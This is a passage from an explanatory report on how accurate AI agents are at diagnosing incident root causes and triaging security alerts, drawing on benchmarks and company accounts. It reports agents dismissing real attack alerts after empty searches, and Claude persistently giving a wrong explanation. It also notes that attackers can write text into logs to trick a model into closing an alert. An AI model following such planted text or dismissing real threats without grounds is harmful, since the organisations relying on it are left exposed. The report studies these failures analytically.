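When one of these was present, accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This is a correlation, and a difficult incident could cause both the stalling and the wrong answer.

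Surprisingly, runs that relied on evidence too weak for their claims, the failure closest to an ungrounded answer, were correct more often. The researchers attribute this to their scoring, which counted a run as correct if any of its three explanations was right and as flawed if any was poorly supported. A run could therefore count as both because its first explanation was correct and its third was weak, so the result can't show whether poorly supported answers are less reliable.

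The labels also depend on GPT-5's judgment. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labeled records, and they report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They don't specify whether this compares GPT-5 with the researchers or the researchers with each other, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5 was accurate.

More data sometimes made the reasoning worse. Leaving out alerts based on traces raised accuracy by up to seven percentage points. With those alerts included, the models concentrated on which service called which and overlooked other connections, such as the machine a service ran on.

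Wang and colleagues saw related mistakes in the failed runs they read. Agents took missing logs to mean there was nothing to find, although a component that is down writes no logs. Agents could also create misleading evidence. For example, an agent that tests a connection on the wrong port gets a refusal, and may mistake it for a symptom of the incident.

Stronger models may not solve this on their own. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues ran five models on all of OpenRCA and sorted the failures into twelve recurring pitfalls. According to Gopal and Krishnan's summary, the most common pitfalls persisted in both weaker and stronger models, and better prompts alone did not remove them.

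### Bad reasoning or ambiguous data

An agent can also name the wrong cause because the data doesn't single out the right one. Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate such errors from reasoning errors in the audit that also supplied their rules for recognizing faults. A second agent, given the correct answers to 70 cases from OpenRCA's market, compared the evidence for those answers with the first agent's reasoning. They classed an error as a reasoning gap if the available sources contained the necessary signal, and as data ambiguity if none did.

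By this audit, 14 cases were correct, 28 were reasoning gaps and one was ambiguous. The other 27 were mixed, because the verdict differed between the component, the reason and the start time. Counting those three elements separately, the audit found that the first agent got 130 wrong. Of these errors, 120 were reasoning gaps and ten were ambiguous, eight of which concerned the reason for the failure.

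The audit probably overstates the role of reasoning because it started from the correct answers, and Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge that their count of ambiguous cases is a minimum. They also had two site reliability engineers from their company classify 30 of the errors. The engineers agreed with the audit (kappas of 0.70 and 0.92) more than with each other (0.63). But they had also seen the correct answers, so their agreement doesn't rule out the same bias.

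Some cases are convincing anyway. In one, the true cause was heavy disk reading by the shop's shipping service. The agent listed shipping as a candidate, with the right start time, and described its disk reads as very large. It then dismissed shipping because its trouble began later, and chose checkout instead. Shipping had read about 2,400 MB and checkout about 16 MB, but the agent had written down only checkout's figure, so it never compared the two.

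The rules that Gopal and Krishnan derived from these audits address such mistakes directly. Under one rule for heavy disk reading, the agent should look for reads that jump from almost nothing to a very high level, and prefer that explanation even if processor use is also abnormal. The 158 rules, which cover 15 types of fault, raised the share of cases solved on the market's other deployment from 14.10% to 35.90%. This gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

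This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding about prompts, because the rules supply knowledge about the system as well as instructions, though the two aren't clearly separate. Of the 158 rules, 37 deal with when a fault began or which candidate to prefer, and seven of them contradict the agent's original instruction to favor the earliest anomaly.

### Does the operator need the evidence?

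Naming the right component shortens an engineer's search, even if the agent's investigation was incomplete. Experienced people also act on familiar error messages without confirming every step in the causal chain. Thoroughness also costs money. On the shop, Codex used 2.3 times as many tokens as the basic agent, while accuracy rose only from 0.81 to 0.86. If a human will check the diagnosis before acting, an incomplete investigation mostly leaves them more to check.

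But this argument assumes that the answer is correct, which the operator doesn't yet know. Even excluding TrainTicket's hard faults, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer about one time in five when its evidence was incomplete, compared with about one time in 25 when its evidence was complete. An operator has no evidence graph for a new incident, but could list the checks needed for recurring faults and see whether the agent did those checks.

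The repair may also depend on a fact the agent didn't check. In one TrainTicket incident, the login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw the refused connections, confirmed that the address was unreachable and correctly diagnosed a wrong port. But it never looked up the port the database was using, which was 3306. A system that acted on this diagnosis automatically would have the setting to change but not its correct value.

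Saving successful runs as examples for later investigations doesn't seem to teach a company's agents to stop early. Wang and colleagues showed three cheaper models successful GPT-5 runs from similar incidents, and many of those runs probably had incomplete evidence. Average closure still rose, from 0.62 to 0.75 on the shop and from 0.40 to 0.46 on TrainTicket. Accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on the shop and fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56, on TrainTicket.

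Unfamiliar faults are the more serious concern, because an agent that matches an error message to its usual cause will be wrong when the actual cause is different. A direct test would use pairs of incidents with the same early symptoms but different causes, and check whether agents that stopped early on the first got the second wrong. Wang and colleagues, the Waterloo researchers, and Gopal and Krishnan did not run such a test, so it is plausible but unproven that agents that stop early would misdiagnose unfamiliar faults.

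There is some indirect evidence that agents rely on telltale messages. TrainTicket's hard faults overload a processor or disrupt the network without leaving an explicit clue. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy faults but none of the hard ones, and the best of the 11 models solved only 29% of the hard ones. However, the hard faults may also be difficult because agents have to trace a slowdown through 41 services.

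Gopal and Krishnan's rules also helped only with faults that had come up several times before. For fault types with at least four past cases, the agent named the reason correctly in 32 of 56 instances with the rules and 14 without them. For types with only one or two past cases, it was right in one of eight instances either way.

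## How often do models dismiss an alert that was real?

Published tests on security alerts report miss rates from under 3% to 70%. The lowest rates come from tests that give the model the relevant evidence and from an agent that also escalates about a quarter of harmless alerts. When GPT-4.1 had to search for evidence itself, it usually dismissed at least two in five attack alerts.

### Why wrong dismissals stay hidden

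Operators usually discover a wrong diagnosis when the repair fails and the problem, such as a slow checkout page, continues. When a model wrongly dismisses an alert, there is no failed repair to expose the mistake, and the operator's records list the alert as harmless.

Some failures become obvious even after a model dismisses the alert, because they get worse, raise more alerts or make customers complain. But if the model dismisses an alert about a failed backup, the company may not learn of the problem until it needs the backup. Attackers also try to avoid being noticed. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage by cooperating agents, cites the break-in at the retailer Target, where a security product raised alerts that got lost among the others. It also cites IBM's 2025 figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

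Checking the escalated alerts doesn't help much, because it measures precision, not recall. In the best of the five GPT-4.1 results below, an analyst who reviewed all 135 escalated alerts would find one mistake. The other 91 mistakes were real alerts among the 1,112 that the model dismissed.

### Five ways to investigate the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to measure these dismissals. They took four days of recorded activity from a public dataset that includes a staged attack and replayed it through Wazuh, an open-source security monitoring system. Wazuh's rules and a network monitor produced the alerts. An alert counts as real if it matches an event labeled in the dataset as part of the attack.

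The model starts with one alert and can search the rest of the recorded activity. It can look up related alerts, follow a user name or network address, count alerts over a period, or look for unusual patterns. It then decides whether to escalate or dismiss the alert.

Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack. Directory enumeration, in which a program requests many likely web addresses to see which exist, caused 126. A scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, caused another 94. The remaining five came from a search for open network services and from the attacker gaining administrator rights. Most of the harmless alerts were successful mail logins, encrypted connections and generic warnings.

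GPT-4.1 triaged every alert in five ways.

| Method | How the model investigates | Search limit | Attack alerts missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Makes a few searches and answers in one pass | 3 | 91 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its decision | 7 | 115 | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 | 116 | 51.6% |
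| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 15 | 122 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 | 158 | 70.2% |

The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from other figures that Tsegai and colleagues report.

Using more tokens did not reduce the misses. The direct prompt used 5,075 tokens per alert and cost about $0.016. Self-Consistency used 28,002 tokens and missed 31 more attack alerts than the direct prompt. Chain-of-Verification was the most expensive method, using 33,438 tokens and costing about $0.107, and it missed the most attacks. Part of the harm came from self-review, which overturned more right decisions than wrong ones. Tsegai and colleagues don't conclude that extra computation is harmful in itself.

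The methods often missed different alerts. All five missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, but at least one caught each of the other 199. An operator who escalated an alert whenever any of the five methods did would miss only those 26, but would also make 143 false escalations. Only three of the attack alerts were identical to a harmless alert in the logs, so the evidence needed to tell attacks from harmless alerts probably existed in most cases.

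### When a search finds nothing

The model was far more likely to dismiss an attack alert when its searches returned no records. With ReAct, it dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts (47 of 155) when at least one search returned a record, and 98.6% (69 of 70) when none did. With the direct prompt, the rates were 27.6% and 80.0%.

A search can find nothing even when an attack is real. In a second scenario, an agent was investigating a single request from a directory enumeration. It searched for the web address in that request, but the attacker's program had tried that address only once, so the search returned only the original alert, and the agent dismissed the alert. Searching for the sender's network address might have found the rest of the scan.

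An alert that the model dismissed after finding no records was about as likely to come from the attack as one picked at random. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones, so about 82% were correct, and 82% of all alerts in the sample were harmless. Dismissing alerts this way can look like good judgment because most alerts are harmless.

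Longer investigations gave the model more chances to make this mistake. With ReAct, it escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. It also gathered less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, with an average of 0.92 searches returning records compared with 1.24.

This is a correlation, and alerts with few related records may be harder to judge for other reasons. Empty searches also can't explain most of the misses, because the model had found records in 391 of the 602 wrong dismissals across the five methods.

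The same model did much better as part of a different agent. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA, a system of several agents that missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. When they ran only its investigating agent on 300 of the alerts, it missed 4 of 54 attack alerts (7.4%) and used 6,737 tokens per alert. In their published instructions for this agent, they warn that a wrong dismissal is worse than a false escalation, that finding nothing is not evidence that an alert is harmless, and that the alert text may be the only evidence of a scan.

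That advice suits this benchmark very well because nearly all its attack alerts come from scans. The researchers had also refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. So the 7% miss rate might not hold at another company, but the result shows that GPT-4.1's miss rate is not fixed at 40%.

### How 93% accuracy can hide the misses

These are the counts for the direct prompt, the best of the five methods:

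| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 134 | 1 | 135 |
| Dismissed | 91 | 1,021 | 1,112 |
| Total | 225 | 1,022 | 1,247 |

The model missed two in five attack alerts, even though it classified 92.6% of all alerts correctly (1,155 of 1,247). Dismissing every alert would have been correct 82% of the time, because most alerts were not attacks. Of the alerts the model flagged as attacks, 99.3% were real, and 91.8% of its dismissals were correct.

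At a more realistic base rate of 1%, these figures look even better. Suppose that the model treats attack alerts and harmless ones as it did before. Out of 100,000 alerts, 1,000 are real:

- The model escalates 596 real alerts and dismisses 404.
- It escalates about 97 of the 99,000 harmless alerts and dismisses the other 98,903.
- The share of dismissals that are correct is 98,903 / (98,903 + 404), or 99.6%.
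- Accuracy is (596 + 98,903) / 100,000, or 99.5%.

The model still misses 40.4% of the real alerts.

The estimate of 97 false escalations is much less certain than the other estimates because it is based on a single mistake in the original test. The true rate could be more than five times as high. In that case, at a 1% base rate, nearly half of the escalated alerts would be harmless, but about 99.6% of the dismissals would still be correct.

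### What one staged attack can show

ALERT-BENCH's miss rates come from one scenario, which Tsegai and colleagues chose partly because it had the fewest alerts. They ran each method once per alert, and the model they used, from April 2025, is several generations old.

The attack alerts are also very uniform. Of the 225, 187 came from a detection rule for web requests that end in an error, and 33 came from a rule for repeated errors from the same source. Neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample, so a program that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed everything else would catch 220 of the attack alerts with no false escalations.

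Nobody could have picked those two rules without seeing the answers, and the program would do badly on an ordinary website, where broken links and faulty software cause the same errors. But it shows how narrow the test is, because most of the score depends on whether the model recognizes a failed web request as part of a scan, a judgment it makes more than 200 times. A small change in how it reads such requests could greatly shift the miss rate, which may be one reason a differently instructed agent did so much better.

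One activity can trigger many alerts, so missing 40% of the alerts doesn't mean missing 40% of the attacker's activities. With the direct prompt, the model caught 86 of the 126 directory-enumeration alerts and 47 of the 94 WordPress alerts, so analysts would have received many alerts about both scans. It caught only one of the other five alerts. Those five included the attacker gaining administrator rights, which is much more serious than a scan, but five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate.

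### Newer models and more varied attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested newer models on 26 types of attack in a simulated company. The simulation follows Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure and produces 35 kinds of logs. Software first combines weak warning signs about the same person, device or service into one alert. The model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background information about the people and machines involved. If the model judges the alert harmless with at least 70% confidence, the system closes it.

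A two-day run produced 114 alerts, of which 65 were real and 59 contained events from an attack that counted toward the score.

| Set-up | False alerts per day | Attack alerts closed | Attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

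The two models that answered without searching closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 36% to 53% of the attack alerts. The share of attacks lost was lower, at 31% to 44%, because an attack counts as lost only if no alert about it remains. The agent with search tools lost fewer attacks but left more false alerts for the analysts.

The models in this run had evidence of many real attacks but judged it harmless. More than half of the alerts were real, and no answer cited an event that was missing from the supplied material, so neither a shortage of attacks nor invented evidence explains the misses. Attackers can also mislead a model into closing an alert by writing text into the logs.

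Canale got much better results by limiting what the model could decide. In the recommended design, better detection software produces the alerts, and those with a high risk score or a rare, severe warning sign go to analysts whatever the model concludes. The model can close the others only if it reports at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated two-day periods, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25, and it cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

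The model's judgment only partly explains the result. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The model missed four attacks in three new periods generated after the design was final.

Training a small model on labeled alerts helped with familiar attacks. A model with 4 billion parameters wrongly closed 26.9% of attack alerts after training on every attack type in the test, compared with 45.2% for Flash-Lite. Canale then trained the model without ten of the attack types. It wrongly closed 36% of alerts from those ten types and 11% from familiar ones. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised the 36% to between 43% and 86% in six runs.

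According to *CORTEX*, some older triage systems that learn from analysts' past decisions have low reported miss rates. Those rates warrant caution because, if the analysts' decisions also serve as the answer key, an attack that both the analysts and the system dismissed counts as a correct dismissal.

Canale's figures come from a simulation with a single author, and the two-day test is so small that each attack alert changes the result by 1.7 percentage points. The simulation also records every relevant event, which real companies rarely do. Even so, two studies with different models, attacks and evidence both found that a model without special safeguards closed more than a third of the attack alerts.

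### Tests with few misses

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results. Its benchmark, SIABench, includes 100 alerts from one public collection of network traffic, of which 50 are real attacks and 50 are harmless. GPT-5 caught 48 of the attacks and dismissed all the harmless alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all the attacks and dismissed 46 of the harmless alerts. On a second set, with 5 real attacks and 30 harmless alerts, each model missed one attack.

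The base rate of real alerts affects how the models' accuracy figures compare. GPT-4.1's accuracy on ALERT-BENCH was 93%, but it would have been about 80% on a balanced set, where the many easy dismissals would count for less. The base rate doesn't explain the difference in miss rates, which were 4% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4.1.

GPT-5's greater capability is probably not the main reason, because GPT-4o mini, a small model older than GPT-4.1, missed only 7 of the 50 attacks in SIABench (14%). It was much worse at clearing harmless alerts and escalated 18 of those 50.

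The supplied evidence probably matters more. SIABench supplies a recording of about 10,000 packets of network traffic with every alert, and the model has to decide whether the alert is real. The model can choose how to analyze the recording but doesn't have to find it among days of activity, so an unlucky search is much less likely to leave the model without evidence.

The test by Jajodia and colleagues may also have been easier because, in the larger set, attack traffic and harmless traffic come from separate recordings. A model could therefore get the answer right by detecting whether the file contains an attack at all, without working out whether the alert belongs to it. In a company, the same hour of traffic may contain both attack and harmless traffic.

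A small balanced test is also a poor guide to how common false escalations would be when few alerts are real. GPT-5 escalated none of the 80 harmless alerts in the two sets, but its true rate of false escalation could still be almost 5%. At that rate, if 1% of alerts were real, the model could send analysts nearly five harmless alerts for every real one.

An agent can also have a low miss rate when it finds the evidence itself. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services that searches cloud activity records. They recreated attacks from 129 real incident patterns and used a language model to vary the details, which gave 794 cases. The agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks, or 2.9%.

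The agent also escalated 85 of 319 harmless alerts, or 27%, though the results by attack type imply a higher number, about 100. About 60% of the test cases were real, so most escalated alerts still deserved attention. If only 1% of alerts were real, the same agent would escalate about 27 harmless alerts for every real one. By contrast, GPT-4.1 with the direct prompt escalated almost no harmless alerts in ALERT-BENCH but missed many attacks.

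Begimher and colleagues tested their own agent on their own benchmark and don't name the model behind it, so the result needs independent confirmation. They also estimate, from operational data that they don't describe further, that experienced analysts under time pressure catch 85% to 90% of real attacks and clear 70% to 80% of harmless alerts. If that is about right, people miss 10% to 15% of real attacks, and it would be unfair to expect a model to miss none.

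### Alerts from ordinary operations

Operational alerts are about failures that nobody is trying to hide, such as an overloaded server. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large internet company triages them. The company has more than 200 systems, and over 70% of them average at least 200 alerts a minute.

The researchers considered a language model too slow and expensive to read every alert, so a small specialized model first removes about 95% of them. It looks for alerts that keep appearing whether or not anything is wrong, such as one that fires during every nightly restart. DeepSeek-V3 then reads the remaining alerts from each minute, together with relevant company documents, and decides whether anyone needs to act. If it decides that nobody does, the system sends no notification.

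Yu and colleagues checked these decisions against incident reports and found them 98.5% accurate on data from a gaming service. Without the company documents, accuracy fell to 86.5%. This suggests that local knowledge matters in triage, as it did in the root-cause tests where models received rules from past failures.

Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were misses, or how often action was needed. The miss rate can be as high as the error rate divided by the share of cases that needed action. If 10% of cases needed action, a model with an error rate of 1.5% could have missed 15% of them. If only 1% needed action, it could have missed them all. The first filter can also remove a real alert before the language model sees it, so the miss rate for the whole system depends on both the filter and the model.

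The result therefore can't show whether models miss fewer operational problems than attacks. A failure that sets off dozens of alerts should be easier to catch, because the system gets many chances. But models could easily make the mistake with empty searches on operational alerts too, since agents in Cloud-OpsBench misread missing logs in the same way.

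## How accurate are these systems in companies' live operations?

Companies have published few accuracy figures from live operations, and these range from 26% to 94%. Meta says its agent's first hypothesis is right about 40% of the time. At Microsoft, 26% of the investigations that researchers scored reached a definite root cause. Amazon Web Services (AWS) cites 86% and 94% for a product it sells but gives much less detail about the measurements. Engineers usually read the answers before acting, so the figures are weak evidence of how the systems would perform without review.

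### Three systems at Meta

In 2024, Meta described a system that looks for the code change behind a failure. Many teams contribute to the shared repository that holds the company's web code, so thousands of recent changes could be the cause. Simple rules first cut the list to a few hundred, using information such as who owns the affected code. A 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2, further trained on past investigations, then reads up to 20 changes at a time and picks five. It repeats this process on the selected changes until only five remain.

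Meta tested its system on past investigations, using only the information available when each one began. The system's final five candidates included the true cause in 42% of investigations. Five random picks from 300 changes would include it less than 2% of the time, so the ranking was useful. In live use, Meta withholds low-confidence answers, so the lists engineers see may be right more often, but some investigations get no list.

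Meta's newer agent does much more of the investigation itself. According to Mitra's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026), it follows a procedure written by a senior engineer, queries metrics, software releases and configuration changes, and proposes a ranked list of causes. It has investigated more than 1,000 incidents, and its first hypothesis was right about 40% of the time. Engineers decide what to do during the incident and review each investigation afterwards, but Mitra doesn't say who decided which hypotheses were right.

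Meta's 42% and 40% measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean the company made no progress in the two years between them. The older system was counted as correct if any of its five suggestions was right, but the newer agent only if its first suggestion was. If the older system had put the true cause first in half of its successful lists, it would have scored 21% under the newer rule. It also chose from a list of code changes, while the agent has to consider other kinds of cause, such as configuration changes and failing machines. The older system was tested by replaying past investigations of web code, and the agent was tested on live incidents in the systems that recommend content to users.

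Mitra also reports that when the agent and a senior engineer investigate the same incident independently, their top hypotheses match about 80% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the agent being right 40% of the time. If both figures described the same incidents and hypotheses, the engineers would be right at most 60% of the time, counting the 40% where the agent was right and the 20% where the two disagreed. That is possible, since engineers scored only 62% in one small test on a demonstration shop. But the two figures may also come from different incidents or different stages of an investigation. Either way, two matching hypotheses can both be wrong, and some agreement is expected because the agent follows senior engineers' own procedures.

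In December 2024, a configuration change disrupted network routing across Meta. Recovery took more than 50 engineers and 28 hours, according to Meta's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026), the abstract of the talk accompanying Mitra's account. Mitra's most ambitious claim is that an agent might have reduced this to a 15-minute investigation and a rollback to the earlier version, but this is a guess, since the agent never handled the incident.

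A third Meta system, DrP, runs far more often but doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Engineers write each investigation as a program, called an analyzer, which checks a fixed set of possibilities when an alert fires. They test it on past cases and review its code before use. Meta reports that more than 300 teams use DrP's 2,000 analyzers, which run 50,000 analyses a day. It credits DrP with cutting the average time to resolve incidents by 20% to 80%. It gives no accuracy figure, and the 50,000 analyses include any that find nothing.

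DrP's scale therefore isn't evidence that language models diagnose well. *RCACopilot*, which combines fixed data-collection steps with a language model, is easy to misread in the same way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, notes that the data-collection part has been in production longer than the model's predictions and warns against confusing the two.

### Studies of live investigations

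The most informative field study comes from Microsoft. *GraphMind* (2026) describes an assistant that organizes knowledge from past incidents into a graph of causes. On-call engineers at four cloud database services used it in 194 conversations over 12 weeks, all during live incidents. The researchers scored 62 conversations by hand:

- 16 (26%) reached a definite root cause;
- 44 (71%) produced evidence that advanced the investigation;
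- 2 (3%) produced nothing useful.

Most of the other 74% of conversations produced useful evidence without settling on a cause, so 74% is not the assistant's error rate. With only 62 conversations, the true rate behind the 26% could be anywhere from about 17% to 38%, allowing for chance alone. The engineers also contributed to the result. They chose which incidents to bring to the assistant, and the median conversation in the larger group of 143 took four rounds of questions and answers.

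An agent in a real company may also be unable to reach the evidence it needs. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a series of database incidents in a message-sending system at a large technology company. In all five incidents whose cause depended on operations running at the same time, the agent lacked access to some of the information it needed. Companies protect live systems with private networks and identity checks that an agent can't get through on its own.

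The agent's wrong guesses were reasonable inferences from incomplete information, not inventions. They still caused long delays, because the team found out that a guess was wrong by releasing a fix that didn't work, and each release went through a slow process. The study covers one agent in one system, so it can't give a general success rate, but it does show delays that benchmarks leave out, since a wrong answer on a benchmark only lowers a score.

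Engineers can still benefit from a report whose conclusion is wrong. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) evaluated agents that examine failed overnight tests at Westermo, which makes industrial networking equipment. The engineers valued the log entries that the agents found, even when they rejected the agents' proposed cause. Using several agents instead of one took about three times as long and cost twice as much, without improving quality.

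*Log-Insight* (2026) reports that engineers hesitated to act on a model's summary during serious outages. The paper's system therefore lists evidence for each hypothesis that engineers can check, such as a network address that appears in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs from successful requests. The engineers said they adopted the system mainly because they could check such details. Wide use of such a system shows that engineers find the evidence helpful, but it is a poor measure of how often the stated cause is right.

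### Anthropic's experience with Claude

Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, as the first responder when the systems that build and test its code fail. The company's article *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and that in the fastest cases it names the root cause within four minutes. The article doesn't report how often Claude's analysis is correct, but says that its first analysis is sometimes wrong.

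In one incident, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag turned on that morning and advised that it was safe to turn it back off. An engineer asked a colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. When Claude proposes a code fix, the on-call engineer reviews it before merging and deploying.

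Claude has more freedom in triage, where it reads every relevant alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to page an engineer or wait until morning. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude leaves a serious problem waiting, which is the figure an operator would need before copying the arrangement.

Alex Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Claude running for Anthropic's customers, gives a less favorable account. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he says Claude does not fix his team's incidents. He considers it far better than people at gathering data, but unreliable at working out what the data means.

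Palcuie's main example is a recurring cache failure. While Claude writes a reply, the servers save intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to process the whole text again for each new word. If they lose these results, they have to reprocess many prompts at once. On the graph, requests roughly double just as errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time Palcuie asked about this pattern, Claude's answer was that traffic had grown and the company needed more servers. The actual cause was the lost cache, which new servers would not fix.

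Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. Adding an explanation to its instructions helps with this failure, but he expects Claude to mistake correlation for cause in other situations. He also worries that a new colleague would believe the capacity explanation. Meta requires its agent to link every conclusion to a real query result, but that rule wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the numbers on the graph were correct. Claude needed another measurement to tell the two explanations apart, such as how often the servers found results in the cache.

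Claude has also found things that Palcuie would have missed. On New Year's Eve, some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail. Claude traced the errors to the code that processes images, at which point Palcuie would have reported a software bug. Claude then noticed that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images. It found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them unused, and concluded that this was fraud.

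The page for an Anthropic engineer's March 2026 talk at QCon London says that Claude sometimes finds a problem faster than an engineer can and sometimes "feels like an overconfident junior". The talk provides one engineer's examples rather than a success rate. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicize Claude's successes, which makes criticism from its own staff more credible.

### Figures from companies that sell the tools

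AWS sells DevOps Agent, an agent that investigates incidents. techpartner.news' *AWS unveils new 'frontier agents' focused on improving software development lifecycle* reports that it had handled thousands of escalations inside Amazon, with an estimated root-cause identification rate of over 86%. AWS later wrote that customers and partners who tried an early version reported 94% accuracy. The first figure is only an estimate, and the second combines reports from customers who may each have judged accuracy differently.

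AWS's *From AI agent prototype to product* describes how engineers test the agent by injecting faults into test applications. A language model then compares the agent's report with the known cause. To pass, the agent must find the cause through correct reasoning and with the right evidence. In one example, involving a removed permission, the agent passed one of three attempts. It scores 100% on that case if one success in three is enough, but 33% if the score is the share of attempts that passed. The second score matters more to an on-call engineer, who will probably run the investigation once. AWS staff also regularly read samples from real investigations and mark whether the results were accurate, but the article doesn't report how many were.

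Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tests its agent by replaying the company's own past incidents. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford write that hundreds of Datadog teams labeled incidents and that the company aligned a language-model judge's scores with human judgments. They report improvement over the past year but give no accuracy percentage in the text.

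They also describe mistakes the agent made early on. In one incident, a message queue fell behind because it had become slow to record which messages it had processed. One of the agent's 12 queries found this cause, but the others returned dramatic errors from another service, and the agent's summary named the wrong cause. In a second incident, the agent correctly reported that a program had run out of memory but missed the unusually large messages that had filled it. A newer version diagnosed both incidents correctly.

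Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes a single incident that the company's AI agent diagnosed correctly. A database query written with AI had overloaded the company's databases. The agent identified the responsible part of the software in 8 minutes, while the on-call engineers, working separately, took 28. The comparison is useful because both investigated the same live incident and reached the same conclusion.

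A single success story shows only that an agent can solve that kind of incident. If an agent is right 10% of the time and its maker tries it on 20 incidents, the maker has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one success to publish. Readers can learn much more from a company that publishes the results of every incident in a period, including the failures.

Choosing which incidents to count can raise a system's accuracy score. *From DevOps ‘Heart Attacks’ to AI-Powered Diagnostics With Traversal’s AI Agents*, an article on the investor Sequoia Capital's website, claims that Traversal's system has over 90% accuracy "for incidents where the root cause exists in the data". If, for example, the data contained the cause in 60% of incidents, 90% accuracy on those would mean a correct answer in 54% of all incidents. An operator can't know in advance which incidents have their cause in the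 data.

A dash in this table means that the source gives no such information alongside the figure.

| Source and result | Cases counted | Who judged | Live or replayed | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024: cause in top five, 42% | Web-code investigations | Compared with the known cause | Replayed | No |
| Mitra: first hypothesis right, about 40% | Incidents, from more than 1,000 | — | Live | Yes |
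| Mitra: same top hypothesis as an engineer, about 80% | Incidents that both investigated | Compared with the engineer's answer | — | Yes |
| *GraphMind*: definite cause reached, 26% | 62 conversations | Researchers | Live | Yes |
| techpartner.news: cause identified, over 86% | Thousands of escalations at Amazon | — | Live | — |
| AWS: accurate root cause, 94% | — | Customers and partners | — | — |
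| Sequoia Capital: accurate, over 90% | Incidents with the cause in the data | — | — | — |

The highest figures all come from sellers and their backers, who also provide the least detail. The figures may still be true, since a product built for one company's systems may well do better than a general model. But an operator can't use them to predict results on its own incidents.

### Faster repairs and correct diagnoses

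Many companies report time saved instead of accuracy. At Meta, the median time from detecting an incident to stopping the damage fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. An AWS customer reports that its average recovery time fell from 9.07 hours to 3.25. Shan and Ratchford claim a best-case reduction of 95%.

A simple calculation shows why such figures don't establish accuracy. Let h be the time the agent takes to give a hypothesis, v the time an engineer needs to check it, p the probability that it is right, and r the work that remains if it is wrong. Then

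average diagnosis time = h + v + (1 − p)r.

Suppose an engineer working alone needs 60 minutes. The agent answers in 5 minutes, and checking the answer takes another 5. If the answer is wrong, the evidence the agent gathered cuts the engineer's remaining work to 30 minutes. With 40% accuracy, the average is 10 + 0.6 × 30, or 28 minutes, a saving of 53%. Even if the agent were always wrong, the average would be 40 minutes. But if each answer took 40 minutes to check and the evidence didn't help after a wrong one, an agent that was right 80% of the time would only reduce the average to 57 minutes.

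Mitra similarly argues for measuring time, since a correct answer that arrives in 10 minutes but takes 20 to verify may not help the engineer. Time is a sensible measure while an engineer checks every hypothesis. It would be a poor basis for letting the agent act alone, because the time saved depends partly on the engineer rejecting wrong hypotheses.

A service can also recover before anyone knows what was wrong. Palcuie recommends rolling back a suspicious change if that is easy, then checking whether the errors stop. In the slow checkout example, reversing every change made since 14:00 would restore the connection limit without anyone having to work out which change caused the problem. The recovery time would be short even if the agent had wrongly blamed the payment service.

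When a company compares two periods, the median time may also fall because it improved its alerts, trained its engineers or had easier incidents in the second period. Mitra doesn't describe a comparison group of similar incidents handled without the agent. The median can fall even if the worst incidents take longer, and a confident wrong diagnosis could do the most harm in those incidents.

### Outages after wrong decisions by agents

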